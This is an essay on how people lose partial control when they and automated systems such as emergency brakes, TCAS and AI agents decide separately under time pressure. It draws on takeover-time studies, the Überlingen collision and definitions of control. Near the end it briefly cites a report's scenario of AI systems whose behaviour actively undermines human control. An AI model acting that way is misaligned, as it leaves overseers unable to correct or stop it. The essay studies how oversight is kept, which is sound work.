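# Partial loss of human control when people and machines decide separately under time pressure

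## How people and machines divide decisions

When a person and a machine control the same car, aircraft or network and have only a second or two to act, they often decide separately because neither has time to respond to the other. Part of the outcome is then outside human control. Automatic emergency braking is a common example. The system scans the road ahead with radar or a camera, calculates whether the car is about to hit something, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not.

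For example, a driver doing 50 km/h in town comes up behind a stationary car, and a warning sounds. The driver looks up, sees a gap in the next lane and begins to steer for it just as the automatic system brakes hard. The system brakes without input from the driver and cannot determine why the driver is steering. The car may stop in time, get past the stationary car, or hit its corner while braking and turning at once. The outcome depends on how the two uncoordinated decisions combine.

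Regulators have already decided much of how drivers and automatic emergency braking systems share control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) specifies how the system must behave. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that would require the system in new car models from November 2027, reproduces the regulation's current wording. When the system detects an imminent collision, it must demand a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. In good conditions, a passenger car approaching a stationary one at up to 40 km/h must avoid hitting it; at 50 km/h, the regulation allows an impact at up to 25 km/h. The driver can override the system at any time, for example by steering or flooring the accelerator, but the manufacturer decides in advance which actions count, so whether a swerve releases the brakes depends on the car's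 design.

About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 for the United States already had some version of automatic emergency braking, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, intended this rule to make the system compulsory from September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have since left carmakers unsure whether and when the rule will take effect.

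### Wiener's argument about late criticism

The worry that people cannot correct a machine in time is much older than these brakes. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) stated it early and clearly. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. He was arguing against the common belief that people put into a machine everything that comes out of it, and so can step in at any time and change what it does.

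He replied that machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks. A person may be able to understand what a machine is doing, but only long after it has finished. People can still criticize the machine's actions in theory, but too late to change anything. His example was a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

A stop button alone does not ensure human control, which depends on feedback. A person has to know what state things are in before knowing whether to intervene. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about where his limbs are. With such a machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also gave a slower example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold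 stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People can lose control over seconds or months if a machine acts faster than they learn what it is doing.

Wiener drew two practical conclusions. People's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. And when an action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people should check beforehand that they have given the machine the goal they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". He thought two controllers that operate on very different time scales work poorly together, whichever is faster, so he did not blame machines as such.

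His evidence was slight, chiefly programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours. He also conflated the difficulty of understanding a machine with the difficulty of reviewing its decisions in time. A learning machine may be hard to understand at any speed. An emergency brake may follow simple rules that its engineers understand well, but the driver still cannot review its judgement in the second available. Better understanding helps the engineer design the brake but does little for the driver in that second, while giving the brake the right purpose beforehand matters to both of them.

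### Which part of the decision the machine takes

A decision involves more than the moment of choosing. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided it into four stages, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, set out: a person or machine gathers information, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. Designers can hand any of the four to a machine, wholly or in part. (That a machine "chooses" means only that its program selects an action.)

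Emergency braking can be divided into these four stages. Sensors gather distances and speeds. Software interprets them by calculating the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car with only a forward collision warning leaves the choice and the action to the driver. Some cars add what NHTSA calls dynamic brake support. The driver still chooses to brake, but the machine does part of the action by braking harder than the driver did. With crash imminent braking, the machine carries out all four stages alone.

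The machine's share of the work can also vary within a stage, and researchers call these degrees levels of automation. For example, an alarm that identifies a fault does more of the interpreting than a light that shows only that something is wrong, and a machine that recommends a single course of action does more of the choosing than one that lists options.

The division has measurable effects. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, some without help and the others with one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also listed the actions needed, and the third also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance and reduced workload by amounts that depended on how much they took over. Difficulty returning to manual work occurred with the third aid, while insufficient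 checking of the diagnoses occurred with all three.

That last result makes it risky to assume that a machine which only interprets will not affect human judgement. But these were students in a simulator. A study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, found that the stage did matter. Pilots facing ice on the aircraft did worse with wrong information from an aid than with no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was.

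### Who may act and who is acting

Engineers usually describe a person's role by its position relative to the "loop" in which a system observes, chooses and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without either check. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) write that approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and that supervision suits situations in which people may not decide fast enough. They say leaving the human out of the loop can be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

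An emergency brake that kept the driver in the loop would have to wait for the driver's permission, which would defeat its purpose. The UN regulation puts the driver on the loop instead by letting the driver interrupt the braking. These labels describe what the driver is allowed to do but not how much time the driver has to do it. A driver who has only half a second to interrupt the braking is effectively out of the loop for that half second, even though the system is designed to keep the driver on it.

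Giving operators a veto may sometimes make them more attentive. In a 2002 experiment that Manzey and colleagues summarise, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that advised operators on faults with one that also acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with the veto spent more time checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. However, they had a fixed time in which to veto, so the two groups worked under different time pressure. Practice effects made the comparison even less clear.

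Under shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, as when a driver presses the pedal and the machine adds force. Under traded control, they take turns, and a takeover is the passing of control from one to the other. One example of traded control is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since 2014. When the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li, who work at the Air Force's research laboratory, credit it with saving 13 pilots. Its designers had it act only after the point at which a human pilot would have acted, to interfere as little as possible with the mission.

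### Joint decisions, separate decisions and the time budget

A person and a machine can share control without deciding together. In a joint decision, each can respond to the other's judgement before either acts. They decide separately when neither has time to respond to the other's decision, though both decisions affect the same outcome. For example, a driver who steers while the system brakes shares control with the system but decides separately from it.

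Requiring a person's approval does not make a decision joint if that person lacks the time, information or power to refuse. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical computer consultant that has its user collect the data, produces a solution and leaves the user to accept or override it. The user is responsible for the outcome but may have no practical way to judge the solution. Woods saw a danger that such users would either always reject the machine's answers or always accept them without deciding for themselves, and he noted that researchers had already observed this dilemma in existing decision aids and automated control systems. He wanted people to use the machine's output as evidence in their own reasoning.

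Whether a real exchange can happen depends first on the time budget: the time between the first moment a situation can be detected and the last moment at which action still helps. For braking, the arithmetic is short. A car closing at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, and it covers that distance at its present speed in *v*/2*a* seconds. Braking therefore has to begin while the time to collision is still at least that long. If the sensors pick up the obstacle at a time to collision *T*, the budget *B* for avoiding it is

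*B* = *T* − *v*/2*a*

At 50 km/h, with the regulation's minimum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, braking must begin 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise hit an obstacle (ignoring the moment that brakes take to build up force). A stationary car detected 40 metres ahead is 2.9 seconds away, which leaves a time budget of 1.5 seconds. A pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead is 1.1 seconds away, so at that rate of braking it is already too late to stop in time. Braking at 9 metres per second squared, which a good dry road allows, would leave a budget of 0.3 seconds. Braking after the budget runs out can still soften the impact, so the budget for reducing harm is longer than the budget for preventing it.

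The regulation's warning requirements leave very little of this time for an exchange between driver and machine. When a car is closing on another too fast for automatic braking to prevent a collision, the Australian Government's text requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, provided the system can anticipate the collision in time. At 50 km/h the car covers 11 metres in that interval. For a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road, the warning can come as late as the braking itself. A driver warned only then can't respond to the machine's decision until it has started braking, so by definition the two have decided separately.

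Other work covers decisions that allow more time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) examines railways, power grids and air traffic, where operators and AI-based assistants go back and forth over a decision, often under tight time limits. The time available varies widely even within one field. Staff who plan the flow of air traffic up to seven days ahead have ample time to review the software's recommendations, while controllers handling aircraft in flight have far less. In power-grid control, Leyli-abadi and colleagues point to a tool called GridOptions, which gives operators evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is close to what Woods was asking for, but it requires operators to have time to weigh the evidence.

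### Where the problem arises now

People and machines also decide separately under time pressure outside cars and fighter aircraft. In financial markets, trading programs place and withdraw orders in fractions of a second, far faster than a trader can review them. An air-defence crew may have seconds to judge whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner, while a computer is already classifying it. Cyber-defence software can cut a computer off from its network before an analyst has opened the alert. AI agents are programs built on language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. They can take a dozen steps while a person reads about one. In each of these fields, people can suffer a partial loss of control, in which they temporarily lose the power to determine some outcomes but keep it over others or over the system's wider goals.

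People who work on the problem disagree about the remedy. Some think people and machines should keep making decisions together, and that designers should allow enough time for this. Others think people should set limits in advance on when, where and how a machine may act without asking, and then let it act within those limits. Still others think people should slow the machine down or not let it make the decision.

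## Why joint decisions break down when time is short

### The timing condition

Deciding together takes time, and the steps add up. The machine has to detect the situation and display what it has found. The person has to take that in, judge it and reply. Then one of them has to carry out the choice. Let *M* be the time for detection and display, *H* the time for one round of human judgement and reply, *n* the number of rounds and *E* the time for execution. If *B* is the time budget, person and machine can decide jointly only when

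*M* + *nH* + *E* ≤ *B*

with *n* at least 1.

Suppose, with illustrative figures rather than measured ones, that the machine takes 0.1 seconds, each human round takes 3 seconds and acting takes 0.5 seconds. A decision with one round then takes 3.6 seconds, and a decision with two takes 6.6. If 5 seconds are available, the person can answer the machine once but has no time to correct the answer if they misread the display. If only 2 seconds are available, there is no time for even one round, so either the machine acts without the person's input or the person acts without waiting for the machine.

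A faster machine hardly helps, because even if detection and execution took no time, 5 seconds would still allow only one of these rounds and 2 seconds would allow none. To get another round, engineers have to make the system detect the situation sooner, which lengthens *B*, or ask the person something simpler, which shortens *H*. Neither change would have helped the driver in the earlier braking example much, because the budget was only 1.5 seconds.

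*Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, 2016) describes how a driver and an automated car make decisions when time is short. Both assess the road in parallel, and they may reach opposite decisions because sensors and fixed rules pick up different things than a driver's eyes and experience do. With enough time, the car can show its planned path, and a driver who wonders why it is not changing lanes may notice the vehicle in the blind spot. With too little time, software called an arbitrator has to pick one action. In the paper's example, the driver wants to turn one way at a junction and the automation the other. Either turn is fine, but averaging them would send the car straight ahead, which the arbitrator must prevent. The arbitrator can ensure that the car carries out a single action, but the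 driver and the automation have still decided separately, without exchanging reasons.

### When there are too many cases

Joint decisions can also break down when no single case is urgent, if cases arrive faster than a person can review them. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to judge a case properly, and software produces 120 cases an hour. The reviewer can either spend two minutes on each of 30 cases and leave the other 90 unreviewed, or spend only 30 seconds on each case.

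Letting the cases wait only delays the work. The backlog grows by 90 cases an hour, so an eight-hour shift ends with 720 left, or 24 hours of work for one person. Four reviewers could keep up if the cases arrived evenly, but they would fall behind whenever several came in at once.

An organisation might instead send the reviewer only the riskiest quarter of cases. That may well be sensible, but at 120 cases an hour software will probably pick that quarter, and the reviewer will never see a dangerous case that the software ranked as safe. If the reviewer spreads their time evenly across all the cases, the log will contain 120 human approvals an hour, and an auditor won't be able to tell which were nominal approvals by someone who had a quarter of the time they needed.

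### Bainbridge's argument

More time and more reviewers would not solve every case. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people often cannot check a machine's decisions as it makes them, because engineers installed the machine to do the job better than people can. She was writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and other process industries.

She starts with decisions that engineers can specify completely. A computer can make these more quickly than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. A person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. If engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the person's judgement when the two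 disagree, so she concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so a person can sometimes judge a machine's decision without knowing how it was made. An air traffic controller, for example, can see that two aircraft are flying apart without knowing how a computer chose their headings. But this works only if the person can recognize a bad decision in time to reverse it, and a fast machine may not leave enough time. Bainbridge's premise is also weaker than it was in 1983, because programs that learn from data often have no complete specification. The person then has no list of rules to check them against, even when there is plenty of time. This makes monitoring harder, though for a different reason from the one Bainbridge gave.

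She saw two solutions. Engineers can make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is technically less efficient, or they can stop relying on the operator for the fastest events. She thought manual shutdown was usable if the plant could be left alone for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. For failures that develop within a few seconds, such as some in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

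### Out of the loop

*H*, treated so far as a fixed number of seconds, depends in practice on what the person was doing beforehand, and automation tends to lengthen it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only supervises an automatic system has no such feel. If they suddenly have to act, they must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

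People who supervise automation can lose both situation awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Operators who seldom control a process by hand get worse at it, and they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than normal. The automation can also hide a fault while it is still small. For example, a controller that compensates for a leak holds the readings steady until it no longer can, so the operator sees nothing unusual before then.

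Telling people to watch more carefully does little good. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. She also mentioned operators who had to keep a written log and wrote down the numbers without noticing what they were.

The evidence is mixed on whether better situation awareness makes takeovers quicker and better. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) compares several driving studies. In one by Clark, McLaughlin and Feng, drivers with lower awareness were slower to press a button to take back the car. But Jia, Huang and Du found that higher awareness did not always go with shorter takeover times, especially in complex situations. Agrawal and Peeta found that awareness before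 the takeover had no significant effect on its quality, while mental stress made it worse. This suggests that a driver's spare mental capacity matters more than how much they already know about the road, which fits the timing condition quite well, since a person with no spare capacity can't use the information in the time they have.

Automation bias is a separate problem, in which a person has the information available but accepts the machine's output instead of checking it. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a fault because no alarm has sounded. As described earlier, Manzey and colleagues found that students checked the diagnoses too little with all three aids, so the bias can occur even when the machine does not act by itself.

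Time pressure could plausibly make this worse. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on how people decide under time pressure. They focus on the most obvious cues, consider fewer alternatives and, under stress, commit more firmly to their first choice. Groups behave in much the same way and settle early on whatever they can agree about. A recommendation on a screen is a very obvious cue. However, the paper also notes that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under uncertainty, and that people in a hurry may reject a machine's help as uncritically as they accept it. The paper is an overview of other people's research, supplemented by two expert workshops, and does not estimate the size of these effects.

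### How long drivers take to respond

Most measurements of *H* come from cars. At level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals with a sound, light or vibration. Takeover time runs from that signal, or from the hazard if there is no signal, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control.

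*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest synthesis. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 mean takeover times for different experimental conditions. Those means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but this does not directly measure how much individual drivers differ.

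Much of the range comes from what experimenters asked people to do. In one study, participants braked for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Within experiments that compared short and long time budgets, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Across all conditions, the mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. So 2.72 seconds is not a limit on how fast people can respond, and using it as a constant in the timing condition would be a mistake.

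Other factors also shifted the times:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests rest on five or fewer studies each. People respond faster with practice, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. A driver who gets a request to take over for the first time in months will therefore probably be slower than the averages suggest. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

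*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer synthesis of 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 automation, also links larger time budgets to longer takeover times, with an increase of 1.8 percent for each extra second. But it associates urgent requests with takeover times 36.7 percent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found shorter ones. They defined urgency largely by the time available, while the newer analysis estimates the effect of the time budget separately. This difference may explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, and the effect of urgency itself should count as unsettled.

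The spread between drivers matters more for safety than any of these averages. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) describes a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no particular pressure needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The two researchers urged designers to look at the whole range instead of the average. Typically, most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take far longer. If a car allowed only the average time, that minority would still be working out what to do when the car reached the hazard.

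Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that a car give its driver from 5 to 15 seconds to take over. In the experiments they tabulated, drivers first responded after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds, which they treat as a buffer for finishing the manoeuvre and absorbing errors in predicting how long the driver will take. At 120 km/h, a total of 8.65 seconds means that the car has to detect, nearly 290 metres in advance, that it is approaching a situation it cannot handle.

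Giving drivers more time does not always help, though. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, and that performance stops improving once the time budget is long enough. They would like cars to predict how long each driver needs to take over and add a suitable buffer. This is promising in theory, but it depends on estimating the driver's state from cameras and other sensors, and they rate some of the methods for this as still emerging.

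### Reacting is not the same as regaining control

A driver can react by pressing the brake before they have the car under control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) used a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds to measure how long drivers took to regain control from automation. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane, but their steering was steadier from about ten seconds onwards when the switch-off came at predictable intervals.

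That is more than ten times the average takeover time, although an unsteady lane position is not necessarily dangerous. Merat and colleagues also report results for only 37 drivers, all of whom had used the simulator's automation before. Their participant counts are slightly inconsistent, since 46 completed the study and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from level 2 systems on ordinary roads. After reviewing them, they kept the 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, with no turn or planned stop to explain the takeover. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five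 seconds after the switch than at any point in the five seconds before. They estimate that it took a median of 2.1 seconds for the cars to stop closing or for the time to collision to recover, and in about a quarter of cases neither had happened after five seconds.

The recordings show that a hazard can keep growing for a second or more after the driver takes over. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. People take over because a situation is deteriorating, and braking takes a moment to have any effect. Nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the drivers had left it on. These times also can't be compared with the simulator results, because these drivers were responding to what they saw, not to a request from the car.

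Wang and Zhou also show one way the driver and the system can reach different decisions. In 97 of 323 cases in which a car was closing rapidly on another, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible in the video, so the driver could see it, but it was missing, late or inconsistent in the system's own data. Wang and Zhou don't claim to know which component was at fault.

The review of 51 studies also linked shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. It is hard to tell whether haste caused these problems, because drivers respond fastest in the situations that are already most dangerous. In *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies*, Usai, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) give a more direct illustration of haste leading to error. They had 24 people play Tetris in a simulated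 automated car until it asked them to take over. In one scenario, a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane of a motorway and traffic on the left was dense. Eight participants had a display that drew a red wall along the left lane and a green arrow into the right one. Three of the eight steered left anyway and crashed, two of them without pausing to look.

Usai and colleagues think that some participants traded accuracy for speed, but they acknowledge that the drivers may not have noticed or understood the markings. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the display switched off as soon as the driver took over. The result is still a useful warning about the timing condition, because the car had time to display its assessment and the driver had time to act afterwards, yet the advice had no visible effect on what these three drivers did.

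### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, from Moscow to Barcelona, and the freighter had a crew of two. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

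Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. It first gives a traffic advisory, which only alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it gives a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate over a data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

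Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for this airspace. Two were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest, a practice their management had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations and dealing with a delayed Airbus on approach to Friedrichshafen. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, so his screen could not show the visual warning of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe had such a warning, saw the danger about two minutes ahead and tried repeatedly to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

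Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on courses that crossed almost at right angles.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew is already starting down, and the Boeing's crew follows the advisory. |
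| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew acknowledges it. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent. The controller does not take this in. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet. |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that the system was saying "climb". Another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. After the crew acknowledged the second instruction, the controller believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

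Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision on its own. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet beneath it. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

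The timing condition alone does not explain this, because the controller's first instruction came 43 seconds before the collision, which is enough time for a dozen of the three-second rounds in the example above. But TCAS had no input for the controller's instruction, and the controller had no display of its advisories. Information could pass between them only through two busy crews on a shared radio frequency, and the Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report its advisory. A joint decision needs a working channel as well as time, and people are unlikely to set one up when time is short.

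The rules also left it unclear whether the crew should follow the controller or TCAS, and the crew had half a minute left to decide. The BFU found that the international and national regulations on TCAS, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' own procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU still listed the crew's descent against the advisory among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late recognition of the conflict.

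In October 2002, well before finishing its investigation, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey a resolution advisory even when a controller instructs them otherwise. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must follow the advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, must not manoeuvre against it, and must tell the controller as soon as they can. After that report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The controller and the machine still decide separately, but the rules settle in advance which decision the pilots carry out.

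Engineers also changed TCAS itself. The version on board both aircraft could reverse an advisory, for example by telling a descending aircraft to climb, but it did not do this reliably when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. TCAS II version 7.1, which the standards bodies published in 2008, checks whether the aircraft is moving as advised. If one crew is flying against its advisory, the system can reverse both advisories. At Überlingen, it could have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. The European Union required the new version in existing airliners from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Neither change depends on the controller knowing what TCAS has advised, and in much of the world controllers still learn that from the pilot's radio call.

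## What a partial loss of control is and how to measure it

Under the rules adopted after Überlingen, an air traffic controller can't decide whether an aircraft climbs or descends while its crew is following a TCAS advisory. But those rules exist to prevent collisions, which is also the controller's goal. Whether the controller has lost control depends on what control means, and people who write about losing control of AI often don't define it.

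### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. A goal is any state of the world that a person, company or country wants. Their definition of control excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that happen by luck, such as a lottery win. They call the means of reaching a goal a system, which can include machines and other people.

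They think control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Their system needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. It must have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it. And if parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must not conflict with the overall goal, as they would if a delivery company's driver stole the parcels.

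A system with too little time to respond can't meet the capacity requirement. This requirement comes from the cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby, who in 1956 called it the law of requisite variety: a system's range of responses must be at least as wide as the range of disturbances it has to deal with. A heater fails if it is too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard. A powerful heater also fails if its thermostat reads the temperature once a year, because the room will go cold long before the next reading. For this reason, Chin and colleagues treat reaction time as part of capacity.

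They also separate what a system could do in principle from what it will do in practice. An army may have enough guns to repel an attack but be unable to move them into position in time. Similarly, the car's brakes in the earlier example are strong enough, but a driver who needs 2 seconds to respond can't use them within the 1.5-second time budget.

Large numbers can also use up capacity. A missile defence that can shoot down any single missile may fail against a thousand at once, just as the reviewer in the previous section could judge any one case properly but not 120 an hour.

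Some failures in fast situations are not caused by a shortage of time. Chin and colleagues mention the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. A car at town speeds can stop in less time than that, so the main fault was in how the software interpreted what it detected.

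The requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. A truck driver who brakes slightly too late has failed to intervene, but one could equally say that the driver lacked the capacity to respond in time. The requirements can also conflict, because rules that keep part of a system in line with the overall goal usually reduce what that part can do. For example, a car that is allowed to brake but not steer by itself is easier for its driver to predict, but it can't go round a pedestrian who steps out too close for it to stop.

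### Losing control of one goal while keeping another

People pursue goals at several levels, with lower ones serving higher ones. A delivery company wants a particular truck to stay on the road so that it can deliver today's parcels on time, which helps it stay in business. If the truck skids into a ditch, the company loses control of it but can send another and still deliver the parcels. Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody needs complete control at every level.

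A loss at a low level sometimes spreads upwards. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. (Whether many small losses can add up to a large one is a separate matter.)

Chin and colleagues write the relation between goals and systems as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if the system *s* can reliably achieve the goal *g* and "no" if it can't. The notation is mainly a way of keeping track, and it helps with the braking example. Let *g*₁ be the goal of stopping before the stationary car, and *g*₂ the goal of choosing whether to stop or steer round it. For a driver who reacts too slowly, *f*(*g*₁, driver alone) is "no". Adding an automatic brake changes the answer to "yes". But while the brakes are on, the driver loses control of *g*₂, and *f*(*g*₂, driver with automatic brake) is "no", unless the manufacturer has designed the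 brakes to release when the driver swerves.

More control in some areas tends to come with less in others, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. Chin and colleagues illustrate it with a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock. The shepherd controls where the flock ends up, but not where each sheep goes.

People can use this account to explain away almost any loss of control, because they nearly always still achieved some higher goal. An airline could claim to be in control because its aircraft land safely, even if its pilots often have no idea what the autopilot is doing. Chin and colleagues make this easier by deliberately letting whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". They do insist that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level. Naming the goal before the event would also help, since afterwards people will tend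 to pick one they met.

### How other definitions compare

Most definitions of losing control of AI describe something much larger than a few seconds of braking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It distinguished active loss of control, in which the system's behaviour undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

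Nominal approval fits passive loss of control quite well, because the software isn't resisting the reviewer but nobody is really overseeing it either. Emergency braking is not a loss of control scenario by the report's definition. Drivers whose cars brake for them lack the time to oversee the car on that one occasion, but they haven't given up overseeing it, and they regain control as soon as it stops.

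Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, a safety engineering method in which people lose control of a system when it leaves the safe limits they set for it. By this standard, a car that brakes by itself and stops in time is still under control, even though the driver decided nothing. If it brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, control has failed. They also report the opposite view, from Gomez (2025), that losing control over an AI system is itself a psychological harm, whatever happens next.

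People disagree about whether control means getting a good result or having a say in it. Both matter when decisions are too fast to make jointly. If a car brakes by itself and saves the driver's life, the driver may be glad that it stopped and still object to having had no choice. A definition based on only one of the two would leave out either the driver's objection or the benefit of the braking.

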